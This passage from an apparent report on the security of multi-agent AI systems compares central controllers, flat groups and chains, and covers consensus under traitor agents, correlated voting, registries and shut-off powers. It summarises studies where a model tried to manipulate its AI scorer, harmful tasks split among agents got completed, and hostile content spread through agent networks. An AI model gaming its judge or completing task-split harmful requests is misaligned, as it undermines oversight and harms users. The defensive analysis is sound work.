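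The remedies do less to answer the security specialists in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), who say OpenAI's report leaves open what standards, controls and governance the whole industry should adopt. Other companies don't have to follow the changes OpenAI makes to its own procedures. Outsiders also have little evidence of how well the remedies work at OpenAI, because its agreement with Wijk and colleagues excluded the remedies from the investigation.

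## Whether a central controller makes a group safer

OpenAI's agents formed a group with nobody in charge, but some of them became coordinators. A *central controller* is a person, program or agent that can see a group's work, check it and stop it. An orchestrator can be a central controller if its operator gives it those powers.

A central controller can compare reports from different agents and stop a failure that each agent sees only in part. But an attacker who hijacks the controller also gains control of everything it directs, as happened with the orchestrators hijacked in 2025. A decentralised group has no such single point of failure unless its agents share something else, such as Moltbook's database. However, nobody may be able to detect or stop a failure in a decentralised group.

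### One faulty agent in a chain, a flat group or a hierarchy

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) put one faulty agent into each of six systems in an early comparison, *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*. Two systems were chains, two were groups of equals, and two were hierarchies in which a higher-level agent judged the others' work. The agents ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o and did coding, maths, translation and text evaluation. The researchers either rewrote an agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes, or altered its messages, changing a fifth of the lines by default.

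Performance fell by 5.5% in the hierarchies, 10.5% in the flat groups and 23.7% in the chains. Huang and colleagues attribute the smaller drop in the hierarchies to the agent at the top, which sees several answers to the same problem and can reject a bad one. An agent in a chain sees only what the previous agent passed on.

The faulty agent was always a subordinate, though, and never the judge, so the experiment shows that a sound controller can contain a faulty worker but did not test a faulty controller. The comparison may also make the hierarchies look better than they are. Both hierarchies did all four tasks, while one of the chains and one of the flat groups did only coding, which suffered most from errors (a 22.6% drop, compared with 4.7% for translation).

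A group can get some of the benefit without a hierarchy. Huang and colleagues told every agent to challenge the messages it received, and added an inspector to correct the messages. In the two most vulnerable systems, a chain and a flat group, this recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance.

Agents may also try to manipulate a controller that judges them. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, trained the small model Llama 2 7B on documents that mentioned prompt injection, then asked it for film reviews that would get the highest possible score. It tried to manipulate the scorer in 4% of cases when told that the scorer was another model, and never when told that it was a person. The model is old and its training had suggested the idea, so the experiment shows only that such behaviour is possible.

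### Harmful requests and hostile messages

Dividing a task among agents can hide its purpose from them. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave harmful tasks to a single agent and to groups of four specialists, arranged in a star (under one orchestrator), a chain or a mesh (a network with no orchestrator). The table shows how often GPT-4o completed the harmful tasks.

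| Layout | Browser (100 tasks) | Coding (160 tasks) | Desktop (44 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Star | 31% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Chain | 16% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Mesh | 7% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

The star did worst in the browser, probably because each specialist received only a small instruction, such as where to click. Agents in the mesh could see the whole request and refuse it. The chain did worst at coding, where a harmful request had become a design document before it reached the coding agent. The desktop figures are weak evidence, since the star and the chain differ by only three tasks.

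The orchestrator alone didn't cause the problem. With a single worker, it refused 94% of the harmful browser tasks while planning, and the pair completed only 5%. With four specialists, it refused 45%. It received the whole request in both cases, so giving a controller the full task doesn't guarantee that it will check whether the task is harmful.

The mesh at first completed 81% of ordinary browser tasks, compared with 98% for the star. Letting its agents see each other's full history closed that gap, and harmful completions rose only from 7% to 8%. In the desktop tests, however, the same change raised harmful completions from six tasks to eight. Hagag and colleagues found no layout that was safest everywhere. The choice of model mattered more than the layout. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks however the researchers divided the work, and none of the harmful coding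 tasks.

In these tests the attacker was the user. A mesh lets every agent see the user's request, but it also lets a hostile agent talk to all the others. *NetSafe*, a 2024 study summarised in *Topology Matters* (2025), found that groups with more links between agents were easier to corrupt, and that groups built around a hub also deteriorated sharply as hostile content spread. Being farther from the attacker helped protect agents. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which one hostile image spread through a network of up to a million agents. The number of steps this took grew with the logarithm of the network's size, so each doubling of the network added roughly the same small number of steps.

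A hub therefore helps when it can detect a worker's mistake, but does harm when it passes a hostile message to every agent. Shared memory makes recovery harder in any layout. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) warns that restoring a group to its earlier state is much harder than restoring a single agent.

### Reaching agreement when some members lie

A group without a controller still has to make decisions when some of its members are faulty or dishonest. Lamport, Shostak and Pease worked out how many members this takes in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982). They imagined a commander who sends an order to his lieutenants. Any of these generals, including the commander, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he gave. If the generals cannot sign their messages, a group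 needs at least 3*f* + 1 generals to cope with *f* traitors, which means four generals for one traitor and seven for two.

Three generals can't be sure of agreeing on a plan if one of them is a traitor. Suppose the commander tells Lieutenant A to attack, but Lieutenant B tells A that the commander ordered a retreat. Either B is lying or the commander gave two different orders, and A can't tell which. A has to obey the order to attack, because the commander may be loyal. But if the commander did tell B to retreat, B has to obey for the same reason, and the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

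With four generals, each lieutenant tells the other two what order he received, then obeys the majority of the three versions he has. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has a loyal commander's real order in two of his three versions. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and compare the same three versions, so they make the same decision.

This result assumes that messages arrive unaltered, that recipients know who sent them and notice when a message is missing, and that loyal generals follow the procedure exactly. The basic version also assumes that every general can contact every other directly. If the generals use signatures that nobody can forge, a traitor can no longer misreport an order, so the loyal generals can agree however many traitors there are.

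Agreement doesn't make a decision correct. Lamport and colleagues note that if a faulty source supplies meaningless data, the procedure only ensures that everybody uses the same data. Loyal agents could all agree on a false claim from a hostile web page.

Language models also break the assumption that loyal members follow the procedure. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a random number from 0 to 50 and told the group to settle on one of them within 50 rounds. No agent had a reason to prefer any number. In 600 runs with no traitors, the groups succeeded only 41.6% of the time. Qwen3-14B groups succeeded in 67.4% of their runs, and groups using the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Groups of 16 did worse than groups of four. Merely warning the Qwen3-14B agents that traitors might be present lowered their success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

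The researchers then added one to four traitors to eight honest agents. The groups rarely agreed on an invalid number, but they often failed to agree at all. These traitors were weaker than those among the generals because they had to send everyone the same message. An attacker who only wants to stop a group from working may therefore need very little power over it.

Both models are small, so stronger models may do better, and the experiment used only one strategy for the traitors. The agents negotiated in their own words instead of running Lamport and colleagues' procedure. A developer can avoid much of the problem by having ordinary code collect and count the votes.

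*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports much better results for groups of seven agents. On school maths problems, most layouts kept reaching consensus even with six malicious agents, far beyond the classical limit. This is consistent with the theorem, because its limit applies to groups that must succeed whatever the traitors do and whatever is being decided. Honest agents can check a maths answer themselves, which they often can't do with another agent's report of what a supplier said.

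A central controller can't easily tell whether a wrong report is an honest mistake or a deliberate attack. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) treats the two as indistinguishable to the other agents, so *f*, the number of faulty agents the group is designed to tolerate, has to include both. A group whose agents often make mistakes may exceed this limit even without an attacker.

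### Nine votes that may count as one

Suppose nine agents vote on whether to approve a payment, and ordinary code counts the votes. Each agent has a 20% chance of being compromised, and the attacker needs five votes. If each agent is compromised independently of the others, the chance that exactly five are compromised is 126 × 0.2⁵ × 0.8⁴, or about 1.7%, because there are 126 ways to choose five agents from nine. Adding the chances for six, seven, eight and nine gives the attacker about a 2% chance of controlling the vote.

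If one hostile text defeats either all nine agents or none, the attacker wins 20% of the time, so the vote is no safer than a single controller with the same weakness. A group with three copies each of three different models falls in between. If each model has an independent 20% chance of being defeated, the attacker needs to defeat two of the three.

| Who decides | Chance that the attacker wins |
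|---|---|
| One controller | 20% |
| Nine agents that all fall together | 20% |
| Three copies each of three models | 10% |
| Nine agents that fall independently | 2% |

These figures apply when code counts the votes. If the nine agents instead had to reach agreement through unsigned messages, the classical guarantee would hold with at most two compromised agents, because tolerating three requires a group of at least ten. Even if agents fail independently, there is a 26% chance that three or more are compromised.

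Copies of one model, which share its weaknesses, are much closer to falling together. If they also have the same instructions and read the same hostile page, little distinguishes them except the randomness in how they generate text. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a formula for the number of independent voters that *N* correlated ones are worth:

effective voters = *N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*)

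Here *ρ* is the correlation between two voters' results, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. The paper measured correlations of 0.53 to 0.97 among answers from the same model. At those correlations, nine copies would be equivalent to 1.0 to 1.7 independent voters. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten honest copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Together they were right 67.6% of the time, no better than one agent alone (70.2%).

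Models from different companies also tend to fail together. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74–0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. These correlations overstate the models' shared weaknesses, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. Questions with fixed answers avoid that problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

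Mixing models still helps somewhat. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that programs written by different models failed together less often than programs written by the same model. But majority voting brought less than half the improvement it would have if the programs had failed independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends measuring independence directly, and again after every model update, because companies train on overlapping public data.

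These studies measured mistakes made without an attacker, and attacks may carry over less easily between models. The mind viruses described earlier often failed on models they had not evolved against. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that committees of models have made AI judges more resistant to prompt injection. A mixed group probably gains more protection against a carefully worded injection than against a plausible false fact, which could mislead any model that relies on the same document.

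The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve them when the stakes are high. Approval by several copies of one model may add little, so operators should use different models and, where possible, give them separate sources.

### Central functions without full control

Even voting requires some central function, because somebody has to decide who may vote. On Moltbook, where one person could register millions of agents, an attacker could have won any vote without compromising anyone else's agent. Several proposals therefore leave agents under separate control but centralise a few functions.

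Hammond and colleagues divide failures in agent groups into miscoordination between agents with the same goal, conflict between agents with different goals, and collusion between agents that should not cooperate. They expect companies to build communication standards, which make their agents more useful, but to invest too little in incident reporting and monitoring, because much of the benefit would go to others. Government support for those functions may therefore be necessary.

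OWASP's list of ten risks for agents includes insecure communication between agents, cascading failures and rogue agents. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* defines a cascading failure as an error in one agent that spreads through connected workflows. According to SC Media, compromises in such systems can spread faster than people can reason about them. Some central functions therefore have to work automatically, so it matters more who controls them.

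An *agent identifier* links an agent to whoever is responsible for it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's guidance recommends giving each agent its own cryptographic identity. A company could issue identifiers to its own agents, while developers or an independent body could issue them to agents on the open web. DSEwiki's moderator could have used an identifier to find out whom to contact. But a rogue agent might omit its identifier, and an attacker who steals one can pass as a trusted agent. Anyone who can read identifiers across many sites could also track what people do through their agents. Hammond and colleagues warn that monitoring should not intrude on privacy unnecessarily.

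A *registry* lists the agents that may take part. The guidance advises operators to compare it regularly with the agents that are running and to refuse access to any that are not listed. Within a company, the operator would control the registry and could use it to find agents that somebody had created without permission. A registry covering many companies would need an outside body to run it, such as an industry group, a large platform or a government, and that body could exclude competitors or critics. An attacker who could edit the registry could add hostile agents that every participant would then accept.

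A registry also can't establish that approved agents are safe together. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which an attacker divided the work of writing vulnerable code between Claude 3 Opus, which was capable but cautious, and a weaker Llama 2 model whose safeguards the attacker had bypassed. The pair succeeded 43% of the time, compared with less than 3% for either model alone.

The guidance goes further and recommends a central service that checks an agent's identity and permissions at every request. This would catch an agent whose permission had expired, but it comes close to full central control. Anyone who takes control of the service can approve forbidden requests or block legitimate ones. If the service breaks down, the operator has to choose between stopping work and letting unchecked requests through. The guidance generally favours stopping and asking a person when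 the situation is uncertain.

Shared incident reporting is less dangerous to centralise because it gives nobody direct control over the agents. A regulator or industry body could collect reports and warn other operators about an attack before it reaches them. But it could also delay reports that would embarrass a government or a member company. If the reports described unrepaired flaws, a leak would give attackers a list of targets. Publishing a short warning quickly and withholding the technical details until a repair is available would reduce both risks.

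*Shut-off powers* let an operator interrupt or halt its own agents, and the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the cyber security centre's parent agency, advises organisations to have them. But a failure may involve agents with many owners. Hammond and colleagues point to stock exchanges, where automatic circuit breakers pause trading when prices move too sharply. A website or cloud provider could similarly pause agents' messages if the same instruction suddenly appeared in thousands of them.

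An attacker could set off such a pause to disrupt a competitor or a hospital. A platform could use it against a rival's agents, and a government against those of its critics. Automatic pauses should therefore be short, and a separate body should decide whether to extend them and should publish its reasons.

The risk also depends on whether whoever holds central control can only stop agents or can give them new orders too. An attacker who captures a stop switch can cause an outage, but one who captures an orchestrator can direct the whole group. An outage can still be serious, so essential services need a way to keep running without their agents.

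No central controller can shut down every agent. Hammond and colleagues note that open-source systems are hard to restrict once people have them. If an owner runs a downloaded model on a private computer and won't switch it off, other operators can only block its messages and withdraw its access to their own systems.
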